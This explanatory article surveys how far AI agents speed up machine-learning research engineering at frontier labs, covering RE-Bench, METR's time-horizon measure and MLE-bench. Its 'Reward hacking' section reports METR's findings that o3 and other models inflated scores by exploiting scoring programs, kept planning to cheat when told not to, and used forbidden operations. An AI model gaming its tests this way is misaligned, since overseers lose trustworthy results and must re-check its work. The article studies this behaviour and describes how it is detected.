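# How much AI speeds up machine-learning research engineering at frontier labs

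## What research engineering is and how AI's help with it can be measured

Research engineering is the work of building and running the code, experiments and measurements that companies use to develop AI models. Choosing which questions to pursue is a separate job, though the same person often does some of both. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Since 2025, they have handed a growing share of their research engineering to their own models. No one has established how much faster the labs now work as a result. Estimates based on company figures, test scores and outside studies differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

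### How a lab develops a model

A frontier model starts as a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In pre-training, the lab feeds the network an enormous amount of text and adjusts the numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Post-training then makes the model useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens the behaviour that led to success.

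Most of the work happens around those two stages. Before a lab commits its chips to a big run, its staff try many smaller changes and keep the few that help. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's account of how its researchers use AI, someone has to design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, write the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and work the successful idea into a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest.

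Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the job down further, listing more than sixty tasks in the research and development (R&D) that frontier labs do. The tasks are grouped into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, wrote the list because the task descriptions in O*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations, are too general. For example, the entry for computer research scientists opens with a line about solving problems that involve "computer hardware and software".

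Suppose a team suspects that cleaner mathematical text in the training data would make the next model reason better. Someone has to *decide* whether to give the idea people and chips ahead of competing ideas. The team then *designs* a test, choosing which data to clean, how large a model to try it on and what to compare it with. It *builds* the test by writing the filtering code and assembling the dataset. It *runs* the test by launching the training runs, watching them, restoring them when they fail and keeping the computing cluster working. The run phase also includes a quite different job, keeping the company's public service stable. Next the team *analyses* the results, including whether an apparent gain comes from a mistake in the test. Finally, it *communicates* what it found so that others can decide whether the change goes into the core training run.

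Research engineering covers building and running experiments, along with the measurement part of analysis. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) draws a similar distinction between two job titles that most frontier labs use. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and allocate chips. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, keep it from crashing, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and build datasets and simulated environments. The roles overlap, but engineering takes up much of the day. In 2024 interviews with Epoch AI, AI researchers described forming a hypothesis as quick and implementing it as slow.

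AI is used in this work mostly through agents, which are language models that act in steps with tools, for instance by writing code, running it, reading the error message and trying again. An agent's scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, a memory and a loop to work in, and the same model can do noticeably better or worse with a different scaffold. Experiment compute is the chip time that a lab spends on trial runs, as opposed to final training runs or serving customers. An agent may write ten experiments in an afternoon, but each one still needs chips to run. OpenAI says compute is one factor that limits its progress, and that it may limit progress more as other obstacles are removed.

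Epoch AI rated AI's progress on each task from 0 to 5. At 2, AI assists and a person drives. At 3, AI does large pieces of the task under close direction. At 4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI concedes that the ratings are subjective. The task list also describes how people do AI research today, so it would miss progress that AI systems made by working in ways people don't.

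### Capability, uplift and acceleration

Discussions of AI's help with research mix up three quantities. One is capability, which is what a model can do alone on a set task. Capability is measured with a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule.

Uplift is how many times more work a person does in a given time with AI than without it, so it depends on what counts as work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, defines researcher uplift as the factor by which a researcher's total effective output rises. He points out that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) separated uplift in speed from uplift in value, which was judged by what respondents, their teams or their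 leadership would find valuable. The two differ whenever AI makes it easy to do something that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher who produces five extra charts in a morning has gained a lot of speed but perhaps very little value.

Acceleration measures the progress of a whole laboratory. It is how many times faster the lab's models improve than they did over an earlier period. One way to estimate it is to combine many benchmark scores into a single index and check whether the index is rising faster than before. Another is to track how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. If a lab needs half as much this year as last, its methods have become twice as efficient. This kind of improvement is called a compute multiplier.

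A fault at Anthropic shows how much capability and acceleration can differ. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, access to the cluster and little more than some text about the incident. Claude tested one setting at a time, isolated the obscure debugging flag that triggered the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while the company would normally expect it to take two to three days. Anthropic chose the example and made the estimate itself, but the account is plausible.

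The model's capability was high, since it did a job of several days almost unaided. The uplift on that job was large, roughly eight to twelve times if a day means eight working hours. Over the engineer's whole month the uplift was much smaller, because most of the month went on other things. The effect on acceleration was slight. Even if the crashes had stopped all progress towards the next model, the quick fix was a one-time saving of two or three days, about two per cent of a four-month development cycle. The repaired jobs still needed as many chip-hours as before. Rapid repairs would noticeably speed up the lab only if such faults were frequent and held up all other work. A later section works through the arithmetic that connects capability, uplift and acceleration.

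A similar gap appears at the company level. When METR examined Anthropic's research in autumn 2026, staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's benchmark index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the staff figure as very weak evidence because employees had answered informal polls with little effort and because one person's gain does not carry over to a whole company. The two figures would not have to match even if the staff estimate were accurate, because they have different baselines. The staff compared themselves with a world without AI, whereas the index's growth is measured against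 Anthropic's pace before October 2025, when its engineers were already using coding agents.

Acceleration can also have causes other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). A new kind of model can speed up progress whether or not AI helped to invent it. Estimating from outside how much AI speeds up a lab therefore requires estimating both how much progress has accelerated and how much of that acceleration AI caused.

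### Who wants the figure

Companies want to measure this speedup partly so that they can operate safely. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that a lab has to know whether its human reviewers are keeping up with the output of its AI systems, and whether it should put more into safety research. If AI speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safeguards, the safeguards fall behind even though both are moving faster. Several labs, including Anthropic, also have safety policies that require stricter precautions once AI reaches a certain level of skill at AI research.

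Governments may also have to decide what companies must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and how to set regulatory thresholds that match the real pace of automation. Toner and colleagues reported on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, with people from frontier labs, government, academia and civil society. The participants disagreed widely about how likely an extreme speed-up was, but broadly agreed that one was possible and that it could happen inside companies with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside them. The public evidence depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release.

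Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the same point in November 2026. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the rate of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models grow, and that outsiders struggle to gauge that rate because most of the research happens within frontier labs.

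### What benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks are the easiest evidence to get, since anyone with the tasks can repeat the test and companies like to publish good scores. Chan and colleagues value them as an early sign of what AI could automate, but they list many weaknesses. Real research involves far more ambiguous goals, long time scales, coordination between projects and untidy feedback than benchmark tasks do. Rising scores can show that automation is getting closer without showing "how far away we are". Some tests use public material, such as code on GitHub or competitions on Kaggle, and a model that was trained on the answers will score too high. Results also vary with the task setup and the scaffold, so comparing two numbers from different sources is risky.

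Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them. Chan and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026 that saturated all of the company's cybersecurity evaluations. Saturation has since become a problem for tests of AI research and development too. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concluded that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

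The most serious gap in these benchmarks as measures of uplift is that they test agents working alone. Engineers at a lab work with agents, supplying context, changing the agent's direction and taking over parts of the job. A model may therefore save its user hours on a task it fails alone, or pass a task and still be of little use on a real project. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small, old language model, which agents can do, with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code and without a clear criterion of success. Chan and colleagues suggest giving the same tasks to people alone, to AI alone and to the two together. These experiments are expensive because they need skilled engineers, and their results are hard to compare from year to year because the participants change.

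Toner and colleagues rank the work from easiest to hardest as software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. Research engineering covers the first two. They knew of no benchmarks for the last two, and they say one would be hard to make because a realistic test of research judgement needs a lab's codebases, datasets and records of past experiments. These are either company secrets or public, and a model may have trained on anything public. They add that "messy" tasks, those with vague instructions, a lot of context, other people to deal with or no easy measure of success, are badly underrepresented in AI testing generally because clean tasks are easier to write and score.

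A perfect score on the lower half of the ladder would still be compatible with several very different futures that the workshop's participants had in mind. AI might take over an ever larger share of the research, with each gain speeding up the next. This process might also stop early if the extra research yielded too little to drive further gains. Or the remaining human tasks might limit the pace, as in Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that speeding up one part of a system helps less and less once other parts become the bottleneck. Progress might also keep requiring new kinds of work that only people can do. New data may not settle the matter, because people who expect slow progress can say that the automated tasks were the ones that are easy to specify and check, while people who expect fast progress can attribute any bottleneck to poor tooling that will soon improve.

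Evidence from inside the companies shows the speedup more directly than public benchmarks, which Anthropic writes "can't reveal" how much AI is speeding up AI development. Toner and colleagues suggest looking at how labs divide their spending, whom they hire, how large a task they delegate to AI and how much compute they need to reach a fixed result. These signs reflect real use but lag behind it, whereas a benchmark can detect an ability before anyone uses it. Companies also have reasons to keep such data private or publish only the flattering parts. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures, from staff surveys to the share of research spending that goes to compute, and expect none of them to be enough alone.

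Outsiders can at least check benchmark results themselves. Three benchmarks, RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench, have tasks close to a research engineer's daily work, and RE-Bench also tested human experts on the same tasks.

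## RE-Bench and METR's measure of task length

RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) is a set of seven machine-learning tasks that METR released in November 2024. The tasks are meant to resemble a research engineer's daily work. To get human results on the same tasks, Wijk and colleagues (2024) recruited 61 people with machine-learning experience, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. METR later reused the tasks to measure time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate.

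### The seven environments

METR calls each task an environment because it comes with its own machine, files and scoring program. A participant starts with working code that performs poorly and tries to improve a single score. A better result is nearly always possible, so participants keep working until time runs out.

| Environment | What the participant has to do | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
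| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a script that trains a language model run faster without changing what it does | Running time |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write a fast GPU program for a running total | Running time |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model that has a scrambled word table | The repaired model's error in predicting text |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best settings for a run with 100 times more compute | Quality of the predicted settings and accuracy of the predicted error |
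| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a model that fills in missing words, using only a few permitted operations | The model's error |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Train a small model from 2019 to answer questions | How often another model prefers its answers |
| Scaffolding for Rust CodeContest | Write prompts and software that help an older model solve programming puzzles | Share of puzzles solved |

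Most of these tasks are small versions of work that labs do. The scaling-law task, for example, resembles choosing the settings for a big training run when the team has only been able to test far smaller models.

Optimize a Kernel is a good one to follow in detail. A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU, the type of chip that labs use to train neural networks. A GPU has thousands of simple processors that work at the same time, and a kernel is fast when it keeps them all busy. The participant has to write a kernel for a prefix sum, which is a running total. From the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2, it should produce 3, 4, 8 and 10. (In the actual task the kernel also applies a function to the numbers before adding them up.)

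Each total depends on the one before it, so the obvious program adds the numbers one at a time and leaves almost the whole chip idle. The usual method is to cut the list into blocks and have the processors sum all the blocks in parallel. A second step works out the running total of the block sums, and a third adds to each block the sum of everything before it. A good engineer will know this method or find it quickly. Participants spend their hours fitting it to the chip by adjusting the block size, reducing memory traffic and testing whether each change helps. The scoring program times the kernel and compares its output with a known correct answer, so the participant soon learns whether an idea worked.

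Results in milliseconds and results in puzzles solved need a common scale. Wijk and colleagues gave the starting code a score of 0 and a strong reference solution, which an expert had prepared in advance, a score of 1. For the two speed tasks they used the logarithm of the running time, so that each halving of the time earns the same amount. A kernel that takes time T scores

(log T_start − log T) / (log T_start − log T_reference)

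If the starting kernel took 8 milliseconds and the reference took 1, a kernel that took 2 milliseconds would have achieved two of the three halvings needed to match the reference and would score 0.67. A kernel that took half a millisecond would have achieved four halvings and would score 1.33. Scores have no upper limit. In the human trials, 82% of attempts scored above 0 and 24% beat the reference solution.

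### Agents against experts

Wijk and colleagues compared agents with people by giving both the same total number of hours on a task and counting the best result. With a 32-hour budget, the human score was the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, while agents could use the hours for a few long runs or dozens of short ones, each started from scratch. For budgets under eight hours, the human score was based on what experts had reached by that point in their attempts.

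With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agents.

The agents did well early because they knew a lot about machine learning and could write and test a solution more than ten times faster than a person, at much lower cost. An expert with two hours may spend most of that time reading unfamiliar code. In the kernel task, one agent wrote a faster program than any of the experts did, even though the work requires quite specialised knowledge.

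Unlike the experts, the agents mostly failed to learn from their attempts when given more time. Wijk and colleagues saw agents hold on to a wrong assumption when the results contradicted it, and fail to build on their earlier progress. Restarting an agent many times helps only if one short run can reach a good solution, and once one has, further restarts add little. The 32-hour comparison may understate the human advantage because it combines the work of four people who each worked for a day and couldn't build on each other's progress as one person could over four days.

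RE-Bench scores place a program on a scale from a weak starting program to a strong one. An agent that scores 0.4 has not done four times as much work as a person who scores 0.1, so the fourfold lead at two hours is not a fourfold speedup. The scores also do not measure how much faster the person would have been with the agent's help.

### Reward hacking

The 2024 agents ran on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. When METR ran newer models on the same tasks in 2025, some scores were too high to be genuine. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how models raised their scores by exploiting the scoring program or the task's setup instead of doing the task as intended.

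METR looked most closely at o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. It found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a larger collection of software tasks. The rate on RE-Bench was more than 43 times as high, or roughly three runs in ten, and on one RE-Bench task METR eventually found reward hacking in every run. One likely reason is that agents on RE-Bench could read the whole scoring program, which made it easier to exploit and may also have prompted them to try. METR also noted that the RE-Bench tasks were harder and used a different scaffold, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause.

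Reward hacking can badly distort the average score on RE-Bench. Scores on the speed tasks rise with every halving of the running time and have no maximum, so a program that appears to take almost no time can earn an enormous score. With seven tasks, one such result can dominate the average. METR therefore looks for successful reward hacking and removes it from its reported capability results, though it acknowledges that it may miss some cases.

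METR's count of suspicious runs probably misses some cases. METR tested two ways of finding such runs in a set of results from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One was to inspect unusually high scores by hand, and the other was to have a second model read the transcripts. Both methods caught the same two real cases, the transcript reader caught two more, and the score check caught one more. Some cases are also hard to classify. On the restricted-architecture task, agents often used forbidden operations, but METR couldn't tell whether they had learned to break the rule for a higher score or had just lost track of it, so METR left that task out of its count.

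Asking the model to behave differently had little effect. METR added several instructions to one task, including a plain request not to cheat, and o3 still planned to exploit the scoring in a majority of runs. In another version METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, and o3 did so in 14 of 20 attempts. By contrast, METR knew of only one human participant who had cheated in a similar way, even though the participants earned more money for better scores. (People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.)

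Reward hacking reduces the time that agents save a lab, because people have to check the agents' work. An engineer who receives a surprisingly good result from an agent has to find out whether it is real, and METR found that this sometimes requires someone who knows the subject to read the code carefully.

### What the tasks leave out

RE-Bench was the closest public test to a research engineer's work when it appeared, but it has the usual weaknesses of benchmarks. Feedback takes moments in the kernel task, and even the training tasks give a clear result within the eight hours. Each environment contains everything the participant needs, and the goal is always one number that someone else has already chosen.

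RE-Bench has only seven environments, so one lucky or unlucky task can change an agent's average a good deal. METR released the environments and the human results publicly, so later models may have seen solutions in training. Anthropic avoids some of these problems with a private, timed test in which its models speed up training code. A later section covers the results.

RE-Bench tasks give fast feedback and a clear score, which reinforcement learning also needs. A model trained on thousands of tasks of this kind will tend to improve on RE-Bench sooner than on the rest of a research engineer's job. The gains still matter, since labs need faster kernels, but this is a reason to expect faster progress on the benchmark than in the workplace.

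### How METR measures a time horizon

RE-Bench compares scores over a fixed amount of time. METR's later measure instead estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete at a fixed success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR chose length because the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR thought agents usually had the skills for single steps but struggled to string many of them together.

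*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, used tasks from RE-Bench and HCAST along with 66 new, shorter ones. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts, so that times of two hours and eight hours average to four. The testers have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

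METR then runs the model on each task six times, about a thousand runs in all, and reviews suspicious runs for reward hacking. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, a smooth S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half.

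METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, at 16 hours or more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam's critique of forecasts that rely on METR's chart, puts the model's 80% horizon at about four hours. If h is exactly 16, these figures give a β of 1, and the curve predicts 94% success on a one-hour task, 67% on an eight-hour task and 33% on a 32-hour task. In 2024, experts began to overtake agents at eight hours, the length of a RE-Bench attempt, but the curve now predicts that the model will usually succeed on tasks of that length. This prediction is an average over METR's whole suite, in which RE-Bench supplies a small share of the tasks, and not a new score against the original 61 experts.

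A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average, and a model can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others of similar length. GPT-5, whose horizon METR first put at about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An engineer who learns which tasks fall in which group can get much more out of the model than the average suggests.

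METR says that its human time estimates probably overstate how long a professional would need for similar work in a familiar project, because its testers start each task without prior context, like a new employee or a freelancer. Naam cites an estimate that the gap could be as much as tenfold. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

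### The trend and its ceiling

The original paper estimated o3's horizon at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Results for later models supported the faster rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted a best horizon of around 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she thought this prediction was much too conservative.

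METR's estimates of task length depend on which tasks are in the suite. METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. With older models rated lower and newer ones higher, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thought the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The models hadn't changed, so a fair part of the apparent speed of progress was due to the choice of tasks.

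The more serious problem is that the suite has too few tasks hard enough for the newest models. Locating the 50% point on the curve requires enough tasks on both sides of it, including some the model passes and some it fails. Once a model passes nearly everything, the position of the curve depends on a handful of very long tasks, and Cotra points out that human times are more often guesses for these tasks than for others. The uncertainty has grown as a result. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, METR's best estimate was two hours and 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, a little under a fivefold spread. For Opus 4.6 the range was 5.3 to 66 hours, more than a twelvefold spread.

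METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described even the enlarged suite as "now nearly saturated". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The measurement for Mythos is best understood as a lower limit, because models with true horizons of 20 and 60 hours might perform much the same on these tasks.

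Two independent re-analyses have tested the trend below that ceiling. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. As a result, the early part of the trend looks more impressive than it was. The more recent doublings are easier to compare with each other because they lie in the range where METR's assumption roughly holds.

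*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human times, which METR treats as exact although some rest on a few attempts and others on an estimate. Accounting for this uncertainty and for failed human attempts changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons changed much more. Including the failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.6, the range would be about five to 28 hours.

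The doubling time is more reliable because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor scales all the horizons equally and leaves their growth rate unchanged. But if METR assigned stronger testers to the harder tasks, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easier tasks, and the slope of the trend would be wrong. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this and has asked METR for the data.

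### The November 2026 update

METR responded to the ceiling by adding harder tasks. The November update from Kinniment and colleagues includes some that would take people far longer than anything in the original suite, and some with no automatic score. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, close to the top of the range that Cotra thought likely in January. But the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so the criticisms of the human times apply to this result at least as strongly as to the earlier ones.

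Models did less well on tasks without an automatic score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports some improvement on evaluation design. Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". In Faisal's account, however, no model clears the bar.

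Designing evaluations is part of research engineering. A model that can do a week of well-specified coding but can't yet design a useful test would therefore leave a research engineer with plenty to do, including the part of the job that is hardest to delegate and check.

Naam thinks the gap between models' benchmark horizons and their performance on real work is much wider than most forecasters allow. He compares figures that OpenAI and Google have published about tasks from their own staff with horizons that he extrapolates from benchmark scores. By his calculation, models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference arises because task length is measured by how long people take, and company staff, who know their own projects, usually need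 less time than METR's testers. That might account for a factor of ten. The remaining factor of three or four would come from messy instructions, unclear goals and other difficulties that benchmarks remove. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the 16-minute figure includes Naam's own adjustment for tasks that were impossible or badly described.

Even an accurate horizon would not be enough to calculate how much time an engineer saves. Suppose a task takes an engineer four hours and an agent succeeds at it half the time. If writing the instructions and checking the result takes half an hour, and the engineer does the whole job by hand after a failure, the expected time is two and a half hours, a speedup of 1.6 times. If checking is difficult and the overhead is two hours, the expected time is four hours and the engineer saves nothing. With an 80% success rate and the half-hour overhead,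 the speedup would be about three times. A longer horizon helps because the agent succeeds more often on shorter tasks, but METR's chart doesn't include the time spent checking.

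## MLE-bench and machine-learning competitions

MLE-bench is a set of 75 past machine-learning competitions that OpenAI released in October 2024 to test AI agents. The competitions come from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the model that predicts best on a given dataset. An agent works on each competition as if it were still open, and a grading program compares its entry with the human competitors' entries. The main score is the share of attempts that earn a medal. The best agent in 2024 earned a medal in about 17% of attempts, and several agents passed 70% in 2026.

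### How a competition becomes a test

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built *MLE-bench* from 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions. They dropped the less strictly vetted "community" competitions, which left 586, and checked those by hand for relevance to modern machine-learning work. Each competition also needed a clear description and a score that they could compute on their own machines. They sorted the 75 that remained by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. The Low tier has 22 competitions that would take under two hours, the Medium tier has 38 that would take two to ten hours, and the High tier has 15 that would take longer.

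In a Kaggle competition, entrants receive training examples with the answers and test examples without them. Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after the competition ends, so OpenAI's team usually made a new test set from part of the public training data, typically a tenth of it. They checked that a sample entry scored about the same on the old and new test sets. Agents therefore have somewhat less training data than the human entrants and a different test set.

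An agent gets 24 hours to produce a file of predictions on a machine with 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory and one mid-range GPU. It can run a program to check the file's format as often as it likes, but the program does not show the score. The agent may not look up other people's solutions, and it must train a model to make the predictions, because a language model might otherwise fill in answers it remembers.

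Medals follow Kaggle's own rules, which depend on how many teams entered.

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% of the field |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% of the field |

### One competition from data to medal

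In the Statoil iceberg competition, a Medium task, entrants had to tell icebergs from ships in satellite radar images. Kaggle supplied 1,604 labeled images and about 8,400 unlabeled ones. MLE-bench uses only the labeled images and withholds the labels for a fifth of them, so an agent receives about 1,283 labeled images and 321 unlabeled ones. The agent must estimate the probability that each unlabeled image shows an iceberg.

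The score is the log loss, and lower is better:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

N is the number of test images, and p is the probability that the entry gave to the correct answer for each one. An entry that gives 50% for every image has a loss of 0.693. Since 3,330 teams took part, a bronze medal requires a score that would place in the top 333, a silver in the top 166 and a gold in the top 16. The gold threshold is a loss of 0.11374, according to *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026).

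Huawei's *ScienceFlow* (2026), which describes a research agent of the same name, traces one 24-hour run on this task. The agent first trained several convolutional neural networks, a common type of image model, and reached a loss of 0.110 on training images it had set aside to check its work. When adding more networks didn't help, it returned to an earlier saved version and trained a decision-tree model on the networks' outputs and the radar angle. When progress stalled again, it went back once more, combined networks of two sizes and reached 0.0597. This is far better than the gold-medal threshold, but a loss on images that guided the search tends to be too optimistic. Medals depend on the 321 test images, and all three of the agent's runs earned one.

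Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) report test scores for two other agents in *Praxist*. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, scored 0.1451 with the model Claude Opus 4.8 and took a bronze. Their own agent, Praxist, scored 0.1271 and took a silver. The typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct answer was 86% for the bronze entry, 88% for the silver entry and 89% at the gold line. A single image can decide the medal, because giving the truth a probability of only 1% on one image out of 321 raises an agent's loss by about 0.014, more than the gap between Praxist's silver and a gold.

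### Results in 2024

OpenAI tested its 2024 model GPT-4o with three scaffolds. AIDE, which Weco AI had built for Kaggle-style problems, earned medals in 8.7% of attempts, compared with 4.4% for OpenHands and 0.8% for MLAB, both general-purpose scaffolds. AIDE keeps a tree of candidate programs and repeatedly has the model fix or improve the promising ones until time runs out, whereas the other two often stopped early, sometimes within minutes.

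With AIDE, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview did best, earning medals in 16.9% of attempts, compared with 7.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.0% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Many failures were basic. GPT-4o with AIDE produced no valid entry in 45% of attempts, and agents often crashed their own runs by overloading the machine's memory or disk.

To estimate the effect of repeated attempts, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues ran the same agent many times on each competition. If c of n attempts earned medals, the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes at least one medal is

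1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four medals in 16 attempts, one attempt has a 25% chance and two have 45%. Averaged over all the competitions, o1-preview rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight.

This calculation assumes that someone can tell which attempt was the good one. An agent has to choose using its own validation data, and AIDE sometimes chose badly. When OpenAI's team gave GPT-4o 100 hours per competition, its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%, but the number of medals fell at some points during those runs because AIDE had replaced a better entry with a worse one. Hardware made little difference. GPT-4o earned medals in 9.1% of attempts with no GPU and 10.2% with two, both within the noise, and the team found no attempt to use the second GPU in the logs it read.

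### Had the models seen the competitions?

Kaggle winners often post their methods, so a model may have read the solution during training. To test whether this affected scores, OpenAI's team measured the average probability that GPT-4o's base model gave to each word fragment in a competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. Language models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Scores were not higher on competitions that the model seemed to know better. The team also rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove the competition's name and any mention of Kaggle. GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.4% with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals.

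Both tests cover only GPT-4o, and the team said they could not draw conclusions about later models. The disguised competitions also keep their original datasets, which a model could recognise from the columns. It would be even harder to detect whether a model knew a general strategy that had worked for past winners. Still, the tests make it unlikely that GPT-4o won its few medals by remembering solutions.

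OpenAI's *MLE-bench* page on GitHub lists four competitions whose data files reveal the test answers or come close to it. In one, agents have to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeed, and one column in the data reveals the outcome. OpenAI has postponed fixing these tasks until a second version so that scores already on the leaderboard remain comparable.

### Scores since launch

The best medal rate has roughly quadrupled in two years. The table shows some of the steps, taken from OpenAI's leaderboard up to February 2026 and from the developers' own reports after that. (OpenAI gives the original AIDE result as 17.1%.)

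| Date | Agent and model | Medal rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE with o1-preview | 17.1% | 24 hours |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo with o3 | 31.6% | 24 hours |
| November 2025 | Thesis with GPT-5-Codex | 48.4% | 24 hours |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve with Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3% | 12 hours |
| August 2026 | ScienceFlow with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.2% | 24 hours, up to two GPUs |
| August 2026 | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.3% | One pass through the tasks, five left unscored |
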